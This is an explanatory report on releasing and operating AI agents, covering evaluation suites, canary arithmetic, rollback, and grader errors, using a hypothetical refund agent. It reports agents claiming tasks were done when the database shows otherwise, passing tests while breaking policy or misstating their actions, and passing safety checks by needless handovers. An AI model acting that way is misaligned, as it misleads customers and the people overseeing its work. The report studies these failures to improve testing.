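# Production pipelines for AI agents: testing, telemetry, rollback, incident handling and ownership

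## What an AI agent is and what its production pipeline must control

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change systems outside the model. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and operate business software. A production pipeline is the set of tests, records, controls and duties a company uses to release an agent to real users and keep it under control afterwards. The term and most of the methods come from ordinary software engineering, and much of the subject concerns cases where those methods don't work for agents.

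An online shop might use a refund agent that receives 10,000 requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the customer's order, applies the shop's refund policy, and then issues a payment, declines the request, or hands the customer to a member of staff.

### The agent, its tests and its records

The refund agent consists of a language model and a harness. The harness is made up of the prompt that contains the policy, the tools for reading orders and making payments, the memory, the permissions that cap a payment, and the loop that feeds each tool result back to the model until the job ends. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and model together. Raising the payment cap or rewording a tool's description therefore produces a different agent, even though the model stays the same.

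A test case is a task with a defined starting state, an input and a rule for judging success. A grader applies the rule, and can be a program, a person or another language model (a model judge). Anthropic describes a test in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. Another check searches the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and a model judge assesses the conversation for empathy, clarity and agreement with the policy text. The database check matters most to the shop, because an agent can say it has paid a refund when it hasn't. An evaluation suite is a versioned set of test cases that the team runs before each release.

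The live agent also needs records. A trace records one run's model calls, tool calls, inputs, results and timings in order. Telemetry is all the data a running agent sends out about its operation, including traces, error counts and the hourly total of refunds. A release puts a new version into service, and its release manifest lists the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, policies and graders that ship together. Without a manifest, "yesterday's version" of the refund agent is undefined, and a team trying to restore it could combine an old prompt with a new payment tool that nobody had tested together.

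### Why ordinary release practice is not enough

A team that runs an agent deals every day with erratic tests, hidden faults and payments that nobody can reverse. Ordinary software has these problems too, but its engineers can usually treat them as exceptions.

An AI agent can produce different results from the same request. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated airline customer service. Results varied even though they set temperature, the parameter that controls random word choice, to zero wherever a model allowed it. They attribute the variation to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. They scored the consistency of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that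 always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model and had improved little over 24 months of releases. The newest models in the sample were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the figures describe the middle of 2026. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, also found inconsistent results on 108 longer professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five identical runs.

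One passed test is therefore weak evidence for a release decision. If the refund agent handles damaged goods correctly in four runs out of five, it has an 80% chance of passing a single test but only a 33% chance of passing five in a row. At this shop's volume, even an agent that gets 99% of requests right makes 100 mistakes a day. Mistakes with money are likely to be among them, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the simulated customer service that Rabanser and colleagues used.

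Many of these mistakes raise no alarm. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined public benchmark runs for "false success", where the agent reports that it finished a job but the database shows that it did not. The conversation ends politely and the server logs no error. In the retail tasks, 895 of 4,029 runs failed, and 47% of those failures were false successes, or about one in ten of all runs. The customers were simulated, and the share depends heavily on the setting. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, 3% of failures were false successes.

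The tools can mislead the agent in the same way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* concerns tool replies that look successful but do not answer the request.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports tests based on faults in 15 real APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), in which an agent without safeguards gave wrong answers 74% of the time. At the shop, an order system might ignore a date filter and return last year's purchase, which the agent would then refund. Extensive testing does not rule out such failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies one personal assistant in daily use that had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. The model still turned some error messages into fluent, plausible text for the user. Because the study covers only one system, it shows that this happens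 but not how often.

The agent also depends on a model that the shop rents. Researchers who queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and again in June 2023 found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions, and the provider had not disclosed when or how it changed them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recounts that case and distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind the name. Either can change the refund agent's behavior even when nobody at the shop has touched the code.

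A customer can protect itself by requesting a fixed, dated snapshot of the model, if the provider offers one. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked nine providers. All nine had versioned names, five documented snapshots that a customer can pin, and two published which snapshot a general name currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety evaluations describe, so a customer that pins a snapshot must still trust the provider.

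Silent changes are also hard to prove from outside. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of a silent change, but ordinary variation between runs would explain it just as well, and only repeated runs on both days could distinguish the two explanations. Announced changes are easier to handle, though they come often. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the life of a model version at 12 to 18 months and recommends treating each migration as a release. That seems right for the refund agent, since a new model may apply the same policy more strictly than the old one.

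### Release rollback and action undo

The refund agent also moves money. Suppose the shop ships a new prompt at midnight that leads the agent to refund delivery charges the policy excludes. The error affects 3% of requests, and the agent has made 300 wrong payments by the time someone notices the following midnight.

Release rollback puts the previous version of the agent back into service. It may take a minute, and it protects the next day's requests but does not recover wrong payments already made. Recovering those requires action undo, which means repairing what the agent has already changed in the world. Staff must find the 300 payments in the traces, decide which are worth reclaiming, and ask for the money back. A successful reclaim is a compensating action, which offsets the payment without erasing it, and the customer still remembers both. Rollback is still necessary, because without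 it the agent keeps making wrong payments while staff repair the old ones.

Vendors use "rollback" to mean two different things. In the documentation of DigitalOcean, a cloud company, it means returning an agent to an earlier version, which works only while that version's knowledge bases, routes and guardrails remain available. In *What Is AI Rollback?*, a page from the backup company Veeam, it means reversing what an AI system did to data and systems. A company that has bought one capability may wrongly believe it also has the other.

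Some effects cannot be undone. The shop can restore a row in its own database, but a sent email or a completed bank transfer is in a system that someone else controls. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works on agents that keep memory over time, and only 27 of them expose any rollback mechanism. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compensation can also fail. At the shop, for example, a customer may refuse to pay. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore advises identifying irreversible actions before a new version goes live and putting stricter controls on them. For the refund agent, that could mean a low payment cap or a person's approval above it.

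### The five parts of a pipeline

Each part of the pipeline supplies something that another part needs.

| Part | Work for the refund agent | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the evaluation suite on a proposed version | A manifest with test results, for the release decision and for comparison with live behaviour |
| Telemetry | Records live runs and payments | Alarms and traces, for rollback and repair |
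| Rollback and undo | Restores the old version and corrects wrong payments | A list of corrected and outstanding payments, for the incident team |
| Incident handling | Coordinates the response and looks for causes | A post-mortem (a written account of causes, timeline and remedies) and new test cases, for testing |
| Ownership | Settles who may release, stop and answer for the agent | Limits and decisions, for the other four parts |

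*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes evaluation and operation as a chain of dependencies, in which a weakness at one layer can invalidate conclusions at later layers. The refund agent has the same problem. Staff cannot find the 300 wrong payments if its traces omit the payment reference, and the same wording can ship again a month later if the post-mortem doesn't produce a new test case.

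The product owner decides what the agent is for, answers for its behaviour and can have it stopped. The on-call engineer responds to alarms during a shift and restores service. The risk function, whose staff are independent of the product team, challenges and approves the risks that team takes. Job titles differ between companies, and *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that a job title shows what someone is competent to do. Laws and official guidance divide the responsibility further.

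### Where the practices come from

The deployment pipeline began at ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy, where one project's first deployment to production took an entire weekend. An engineer who worked on the project recalls in *Patterns* how the team automated deployment in 2005, so that every change triggered a build and then increasingly thorough tests. Humble and Farley (2010) described the approach in their book *Continuous Delivery*. One of its rules is to build the package once, so that the software in production is exactly the software the team tested. A team that uses a model hosted by an outside provider cannot fully follow this rule, because the model, the agent's most important component, is not in the package.

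On-call practice draws heavily on site reliability engineering, which Google started in 2003 by asking a software engineer to run a production team of seven. Google's *Introduction* to the discipline attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, and the remedies are gradual release, fast detection and safe rollback. It also explains the error budget, which lets a service with a 99.99% availability target be unavailable for the remaining 0.01% of the time. The team can use that allowance to take risks with new releases. Availability is a poor target for the refund agent, which can be available all day and still pay the wrong people. An error budget for wrong payments would fit better, and at 0.1% it would allow ten a day.

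The clearest precedent for the risk function is in banking. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance on model risk, the danger of financial harm from decisions based on quantitative models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. A bank can apply the principle of effective challenge to a refund agent, but the guidance contains no instructions for doing so.

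### Who produces the evidence

Engineering guides give the most detailed advice, but they usually have no comparison group to show that it works. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, though most use benchmarks with simulated customers. Telemetry studies come closer to real use but often cover only one company's product. Surveys and interviews depend on what teams remember and are willing to admit, and companies choose which post-mortems to publish. Incident records miss failures that nobody noticed or reported, and they seldom include the number of successful runs, so they cannot give a failure rate. Laws establish duties, but they are not evidence that meeting those duties prevents harm.

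Much of the practical advice comes from firms with a commercial interest in it, though that doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic claims in its guide that good tests let customers adopt new models quickly, and it benefits when they do because it sells models. Arize, which published *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, sells evaluation tools. The Arize article describes a new model that seemed much better than its predecessor until an engineer fixed a defect in the test harness and much of the gain disappeared. The new model had started adding row limits to its database queries, which happened to avoid the defect. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), at Google, describe the same problem more generally in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. Developers see a combined score move by a few points and have no idea why.

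Research papers have commercial ties too. Sediqin and colleagues work for the company Centific, and the consortium behind Jönsson and colleagues' framework includes IBM, NetApp, Red Hat and Swedish public agencies. Independent researchers need access to the models, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that prohibit competitive use in ways that may discourage outside evaluation.

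## How engineering guides say a change should be released

Suppose the refund agent refuses refunds to too many customers whose goods arrived damaged. A developer adds to the prompt, "If an item arrived damaged, refund the customer in full." Complaints would fall, but the agent would also take "in full" to include the delivery charge, which the shop's policy excludes. This is the midnight release from the earlier example, and if it goes to every customer at once, it will produce 300 wrong payments a day.

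Engineering guides recommend releasing such a change in stages, each with a rule for continuing and a rule for stopping. No single guide covers every stage, so the table combines several guides and applies them to the refund agent, using their thresholds where they give any.

| Stage | The change goes on if | The team stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | A colleague has reviewed the edit, and the manifest names every component | Any component lacks a fixed version |
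| Component tests | The payment cap, tool formats and approval step work with canned model replies | Any test fails |
| Evaluation gate | Every safety case passes in all of its runs, and so do 95% of ordinary cases | One run breaks a safety rule |
| Replay of past cases | The new version does at least as well as the old one on each type of request | A fault that the team had fixed comes back |
| Shadow running | Staff have looked at the disagreements with the live agent and accept them | The new version proposes payments that the policy forbids |
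| Canary release | Wrong payments stay within the agreed margin for the planned number of requests | Failures exceed the margin, or one payment error is serious |
| Full traffic | Live measurements stay close to the baseline | A measurement crosses its alarm threshold |

### Before the change meets live requests

The edit produces a new release manifest. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) also records the test scores in it and adds a "run manifest" that links each run to its release. When a customer disputes a refund, staff can then tell which prompt was live at the time. Song is an independent researcher who first published parts of the method in Microsoft's documentation for cloud architects. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* gives similar advice and extends version control to tool permissions and escalation thresholds. One mistake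 it lists, which the shop could easily make, is skipping evaluation for a prompt edit because no code has changed.

Song builds the method around a behaviour contract, a list of numbered rules on what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must hold back because it lacks evidence. A business owner approves the rules, and every test refers to them by number. The shop's contract might forbid refunds of delivery charges. The tests tied to that rule would run even if the developer who wrote "in full" had never read the refund policy.

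Component tests check the ordinary code around the model. They are quick and cheap to run, and they show whether the payment cap holds when the model requests a payment above it. The only case study that Song executed is at this level and uses no language model. A function that divided electrical load between two data centres treated a missing record as zero capacity, so it reported a 200 kW shortage that might not exist. The corrected function reported insufficient evidence instead. The refund agent must make the same distinction when the order system times out, because "there is no such order" and "the lookup failed" call for different replies. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* adds integration tests, in which the agent calls real tools in a staging environment. The prompt edit would probably pass all these tests, because it changes neither the code nor the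 tools.

The evaluation gate is the earliest stage likely to catch a faulty change. Song runs each test case three to five times and counts it as passed only if every run succeeds. Safety and authority rules need a perfect score, and ordinary cases need a threshold such as 95%, which Song applies to each scenario separately. In Song's invented example, a developer edits the prompt of an agent that moderates product reviews so that it sends fewer angry reviews to staff. The share of cases passed rises from 91% to 95.5% (Song prints 93.5%, but the example's counts give 95.5%), but the new version also publishes three reviews that contain personal data. Applying the gate to each scenario blocks this version, which would pass a gate based on the average.

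Song also sets a limit on needless refusals and handovers, because an agent could otherwise pass every safety case by sending all its work to staff. Even with a perfect score required, an agent that breaks the rule in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing 20 safety cases run five times each. AWS is less exacting. Its page on automating the path from edit to release, *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, recommends starting with thresholds that match the current agent's scores and tightening them as the agent's record improves.

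Replay runs the new version on requests that the shop has already handled, with stored tool replies in place of live systems. Playing the replies back in their original sequence doesn't work well for agents. If the new prompt leads the agent to look up the policy before the customer's order, it gets the order when it asked for the policy, and the test fails even if the new version works correctly. Song therefore matches each stored reply to the content of the tool call. When the agent does something new, such as offering a replacement item, replay still can't show what would happen next, because there is no record of how the customer would have answered.

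Song compares the two versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version passes and the other fails. If the new prompt fixes 12 past cases and breaks 3, the statistic is (|12 − 3| − 1)² / 15, or about 4.3, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The improvement is statistically significant, but three kinds of customer may still be worse off. Song's other rule helps here. A case that once caught a fault stays in the suite unless a review retires it, and nobody may drop a failing case to get a release through.

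### Shadow running and the canary

In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of each live request and works out what it would do, while the old version keeps serving the customer. The harness intercepts any payment the new version tries to make. A personal blog post, *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends replay first, then shadow running.

*Safe Rollout*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, uses "shadow" differently. An agent first only writes reports, then previews the changes it would make, then makes real changes to a disposable target ("shadow evaluation"), and finally works on the production system. For the refund agent, the third step would mean making real calls to a test account at the payment provider, which could expose duplicate payments and missing permissions that a preview cannot.

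Shadow running suits this fault well. If the shop mirrors all its traffic, the new version will propose about 300 refunds a day that include a delivery charge the live agent leaves out, and a member of staff who looks at a dozen of them will see the pattern. GitHub advises saving each proposal when the agent makes it, because reconstructing it later from logs is unreliable, and recording who made any later correction. The shop has to pay for a second set of model calls. Shadow running also works less well for long conversations. Once the new version asks a question that the live agent didn't, the customer's next message is still a reply to the live agent, so the rest of the comparison means little.

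In a canary release, the new version handles some of the live requests. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes this as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation, with the rest of the service as the control. In Google's example, a version that fails on 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail.

The difficulty for the refund agent is volume. A 1% canary handles 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily requests. Suppose the live agent fails on 2% of requests, a figure that the shop knows well from months of records, and the team wants to detect a rise to 4%. The canary then needs this many requests:

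n = [(1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 480

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a version that fails twice as often, so one in five such versions will still pass. At 100 requests a day, the test takes about five days.

| Rise in failures | Requests needed | Time at 1% of traffic | Time at 5% of traffic |
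|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 1,750 | 17 to 18 days | 3 to 4 days |
| 2% to 4% | about 480 | 5 days | 1 day |
| 2% to 5% | about 230 | 2 to 3 days | half a day |

The delivery-charge fault adds three percentage points, so it belongs in the bottom row. A canary would make about seven wrong delivery refunds before the team had enough evidence, compared with 300 in one day at full traffic.

A version with a 4% failure rate fails about 19 times in 480 requests whether those requests take five days or one, so a larger canary doesn't make that number worse. A small canary does limit the damage from a badly broken version, which would harm 100 customers a day at 1% and 500 at 5%. The shop could reasonably spend a few hours at 1% to check that the version isn't badly broken, then move to 5%.

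The cloud companies recommend starting at about that level. AWS recommends 5–10% of traffic for a new version. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies* recommends 5% for 24 hours, then 25%, 50% and 100% over several days. At this shop, 24 hours at 5% gives 500 requests, just enough to detect a doubling. The sample script on Microsoft's page moves much faster. It checks quality every four hours and adds 20 percentage points of traffic each time the check passes, so the new version would go from 5% to all traffic within 20 hours.

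A larger problem with that script is that it judges the canary by running it on a fixed set of test data and comparing its score with the old version's. If the test data contains no damaged parcel with a delivery charge, the check will miss the fault however many customers the canary has served. The purpose of a canary is to test the new version on live requests, so someone has to grade them. The arithmetic above assumes that the shop knows which requests failed, but a wrong refund looks just like a right one in the server logs. At 100 requests a day, staff could check every canary payment against the policy by hand, which is a good reason to start small.

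The choice of comparison also affects how many requests a canary needs. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, written for a release tool that Netflix and Google developed, recommends comparing the canary with a fresh copy of the old version rather than the existing production system. Both should start at the same time and receive the same amount of traffic, so that warm caches and similar differences don't distort the result. With two groups of equal size, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 requests in each, or more than 11 days if the canary receives 1% of requests. Spinnaker's reasons concern speed and memory use more than wrong decisions. For the refund agent, comparing the canary with the other 99% of requests on the same days seems better, if the shop assigns customers at random. Comparing it with last month would be risky because returns after Christmas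 differ from returns in November.

Teams also tend to check the results every day. If they run the test on each of five days and stop at the first significant difference, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of requests in advance or by setting a stricter threshold for the daily checks. Because Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, a five-day canary allows about one change a week. AWS says the goal of its pipeline is to deploy improvements daily. A shop of this size could do that with a 5% canary, but it would often miss an increase that less than doubled the failure rate. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% within a day, it would need to send about 18% of requests to the canary.

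After the move to full traffic, alarms can trigger a rollback. Microsoft's *Automate rollback procedures* suggests rolling back without human approval in any of four cases: the evaluation score falls by more than 5%, errors exceed twice their usual rate, slow responses exceed 150% of the target time, or more than 1% of replies have the wrong format. Microsoft expects the error alarm to respond within five minutes. The refund shop gets about 35 requests in five minutes, usually with one failure or none, so two failures would already count as double the usual rate. If the shop measured errors over five-minute windows, a healthy agent would set off the alarm in about 15% of them. The rule suits a service with far more traffic. Alarms for errors, delays and malformed replies would also miss a wrongly refunded delivery charge, so the shop needs a separate alarm for that, such as one based on the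 hourly total of delivery charges refunded.

### What a rollback restores

Restoring last week's prompt after an alarm can make an agent worse if its tools or memory have changed since. *The Rollback That Couldn't* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, describes how this can happen to a refund agent. The old prompt tells the agent to use a tool called lookup_order, which another team has since renamed orders.search. The agent's memory also contains many customer notes in the new prompt's format, which the agent treats as instructions from the user when it runs on the old prompt. The team is now running a combination of prompt, tools and memory that nobody has tested, and each group of engineers finds that its own part works.

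Song therefore makes the manifest the unit of rollback, so that the team restores everything in it together. The same applies to agents that depend on one another. If the refund agent relies on a fraud-checking agent and one release changed both, Microsoft advises rolling back both.

The team also has to know which manifest to restore. AWS recommends a designated baseline, a version that the team has explicitly marked as good. The most recent version before the faulty one may have been live for only an hour. Microsoft's cruder sample script activates the first inactive version in its list, which could be one that the shop withdrew last month for overpaying customers.

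AWS sets a target of restoring the baseline in under five minutes, using an automated workflow that a person or an alarm can start. It recommends rehearsing a rollback every quarter and deliberately performing one when the team first builds the pipeline. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* lists problems that teams discover when they first attempt a rollback during an incident: broken stores of old versions, missing permissions, and prompts that no longer match their tools. These are all easy to fix when there is no incident. A useful rehearsal for the refund agent would end with a test refund, to check that the restored agent can reach the payment system.

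Payments already made are not the only things that outlast a complete rollback:

- **Memory.** Notes that the faulty version wrote about customers remain after it has gone. If it recorded that a customer "receives delivery refunds", the old version may go on paying them. The shop needs to label each note with the release that wrote it, so that staff can find and remove the bad ones.
- **Caches and copies.** An earlier post on tianpan.co (2026) points out that one write by an agent can update a record, publish an event, clear a cache and change a search index, in four systems with no shared way of reversing them all.
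- **Runs in progress.** A refund may be waiting for a manager's approval when the rollback happens. If it resumes under the old version, it carries a payment that the new version calculated. The shop can cancel such runs and start them again, or hand them to staff.
- **Database changes.** Atlas (2026), which sells database tools, objects that Anthropic's advice on rollback assumes that teams can simply revert a change. If a release merges two columns of the refund table, the old version may no longer be able to read it. The usual remedy is to add the new column beside the old one and delete the old one only when no version that might return still uses it.

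Full rollback also reverts more than necessary when only one function is faulty. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* recommends switches that disable a single tool while the rest of the agent keeps working. The shop could turn off payments while the agent still answers questions and passes refund requests to staff. This works even before anyone knows which change caused the problem.

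A provider can force a change by retiring the model that the refund agent uses. Song also treats this migration as a release, so the team names the replacement model in a new manifest and repeats the tests. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* illustrates the danger with an imaginary support agent. A prompt edit accidentally removes the instruction to escalate unsolved problems, a model upgrade changes how the agent interprets "escalate", and support tickets disappear unnoticed until users complain.

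The retirement also prevents rollback, because every older manifest names a model that no longer exists. The shop therefore has to finish the new model's canary while the old one is still available, and then choose a new baseline. A team that waits until the last week before retirement will not be able to roll back its release.

### An attempt to turn readiness into a number

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, offers the ProofAgent Index for managers who want one figure that sums up all this evidence before they approve a release. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions: behaviour under test; quality of context, meaning its instructions, tool definitions and guardrails; evidence of compliance with laws and policies; and governance, which covers ownership, approval, monitoring and rollback. Bousetouane works at both the University of Chicago and ProofAgent.ai,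 which has a governance platform where users of its open-source test software can upload their results.

The index is a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights it is (E × Q × C × G)^¼, so one low score pulls the result down sharply. Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10 give about 52, while an ordinary average would give 70. The validation study set the threshold for "ready with caveats" at 65 and for "ready" at 85, so an agent with these scores may not ship, though an ordinary average would have let it ship as "ready with caveats".

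The geometric mean can still let an agent pass with one low score. If the lowest score, governance, rises from 10 to 25 out of 100, the index reaches 65.3 and the agent passes. Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks. A prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of tool permissions or missing compliance evidence caps the index just below the review threshold, whatever the other scores. Missing evidence also counts against the agent in every dimension, so a shop that can't show who approved the refund agent can't make up for it with good test results.

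To validate the index, Bousetouane tested 12 configurations, which combined three Llama models of different strength, two domains (healthcare and finance) and two contexts (poor and rich). The company's software ran each configuration through 25 adversarial turns to calculate the index, then through 10 different turns to decide whether it passed or failed. Eight of the 12 failed. The index had an AUC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen failing configuration scores lower than a randomly chosen passing one 98% of the time, with ties counted as half.

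In Bousetouane's table of scores, every configuration that failed had a score of about 52 or less for behaviour under test, and every one that passed had 96 or more. Behaviour alone therefore has an AUC of 1, not the 0.80 that Bousetouane reports, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the full index predicts failure better. Bousetouane also credits the hard blocks with a small improvement, but the six blocked configurations already scored below 57 on the full index, so the cap changed none of their scores. Two of the failing configurations scored 70 and 80 on the index, which made them "ready with caveats".

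In a larger run of 10,000 adversarial turns on the same grid, defects fell from 66% of turns with the poor context to 18% with the rich one, and from 50% to 0.5% for the middle model. This suggests that the shop would gain more from a clear policy and tighter tool definitions than from a somewhat stronger model. But the rich context improved the instructions, source material, tools, guardrails and governance evidence together, so we can't tell from the study which of them helped. The weakest model still failed on 52% of turns with the rich context, although the index had rated both of its rich-context configurations ready with caveats. The index may be useful as a checklist of evidence to collect, but these data give no reason to trust the combined number over the behaviour tests.

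### Do teams that follow the guides have fewer failures?

The guides do not establish how well these practices work. AWS states that teams with tested rollback recover in minutes while others spend hours, but gives no data. Its pages also recommend Amazon's services at nearly every step, and Microsoft's pages do the same for Azure. Song acknowledges that the paper contains no controlled experiment with a language model, and calls a study of the test stages, with measured time and cost, the most important further work.

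The closest thing to a measured benefit of canary releases is an estimate from ordinary software. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation company Waze's estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Davidovich worked at Waze and Chamley at Google Cloud, which promotes the release tool involved. The estimate may not carry over to agents, because a navigation service's faults are likely to show up in error rates more readily than a refund agent's.

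In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 records on agents that help run networks and cloud services, a field with a long tradition of careful releases. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change systems. They also warn against assuming that a principle borrowed from another field has been tested on agents with permission to act. Most of the release advice for the refund agent is borrowed from other fields.

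A survey that found fewer incidents among teams with canaries and rehearsed rollbacks would be hard to interpret, because careful teams are more likely to adopt these practices and probably have fewer incidents anyway. A company with many agents could get better evidence by introducing the stages to randomly chosen teams at different times and counting wrong actions the same way throughout. Until someone does this, the argument for each stage depends on reasoning about how it works. That argument is strong for canaries, because a faulty version that receives 1% of requests reaches fewer customers than one that receives them all. It is weaker for specific numbers, such as a 95% pass rate, a 5% fall in score or a rehearsal every quarter, because the guides offer no evidence for them.

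## What experiments show about testing agents

Researchers have studied how agents' pass rates are measured by auditing answer keys, comparing model judges with people, replacing simulated customers with real people and running the same tasks repeatedly. No experiment has shown that 95% is the right pass rate for a release. Much of the research uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask for refunds, returns and flight changes, so much of it applies to the refund agent.

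### How a test case is built

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 test cases for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each has a database, tools that read or change it, a policy, and an instruction that only the simulated customer sees. In one shop case, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the agent can do only one of these, the customer wants whichever saves more, and wants to be told both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

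The agent can look things up in any order and word its replies as it likes, but the instruction and the policy together must allow exactly one correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't specify which card should receive the money, for example, two correct runs can end with different databases. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that rarely or never passed.

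A case for the delivery-charge fault might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Starting state | An order for a $40 kettle that arrived broken, with a $6 delivery charge. The same customer has a second, undamaged kettle on another order |
| Simulated customer | Wants "everything back", gives the order number only when asked, and accepts a refusal if the agent explains the rule |
| Allowed tools | Look up a customer, look up an order, issue a refund, hand over to staff |
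| Required final state | One $40 refund to the original card, on the right order, and no other change |
| Required in the reply | The amount, and the fact that the policy excludes delivery charges |
| Forbidden at any point | Paying before checking identity, opening another customer's record, or paying twice, even if the agent corrects it later |

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 test cases with traps that could lead an agent to choose the wrong item or do something the user didn't request. In one, the user asks the agent to forward an email, but two emails in the thread have the same subject, so the agent should ask which one. In another, the user asks it to move a meeting, and the agent must not send unrequested invitations to the outside partners on the guest list. A test database with only one order can't show whether the agent picks the right order.

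The suite also needs cases where the agent should not pay. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands over to a person, so the grader should count that as a success. But in such cases, an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the right state. *Veritas* (2026), a study of program graders, found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, whose reference solution does not change the database. For cases like these, the shop has to check the agent's reply as well.

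### Grading the outcome and grading the path

An outcome grader checks how a run ended, while a path grader checks the steps in its trace. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could pass their outcome check while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return the customer hadn't confirmed.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 judge the traces. The judge checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it passed the benchmark but failed any of these checks. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 78% of Mistral-Large-3's on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher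 success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking on outcome alone (68% to 61%), but a lower one when the judge's checks also counted (16% to 27%).

Human reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 sampled findings by the judge, and about 94–95% of the 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks. They checked only what the judge had flagged, so nobody knows how many violations it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and the method gives a misstated rule the same weight as an unauthorised payment. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in an even higher share of perfect-score runs, 48 of 58 by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it counts skipping a required tool as a violation, which may not have changed the result.

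These errors are the reverse of the false successes that Advani counted, where the agent's closing message was fine but the database was wrong. The refund agent can make both kinds of error, so its test suite needs to grade both the messages and the database.

The path rules should cover steps that matter even when the payment turns out right, such as the identity check. An agent that pays the right person without checking will eventually pay the wrong one. But a rule fixing the order of every step would do more harm than good. The *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) scores how similar an agent's runs are to one another, with 1 meaning identical. Its 13 agents scored 0.82 to 0.89 for their mix of actions but only 0.70 to 0.79 for the order, so a strict sequence check would fail many correct runs.

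### How often graders are wrong

A program grader applies its rule exactly, but the rule can be wrong. An audit in *SABER* (2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, some required a cancellation that the policy forbids, and some tasks asked for changes that were impossible because the date had passed. In the shop tasks, a customer might ask to pay "with the credit card" when several are on file. An agent that follows the policy will fail a case whose answer key violates that policy, and a developer who adjusts the prompt until the case passes makes the agent worse. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected many of the tasks.

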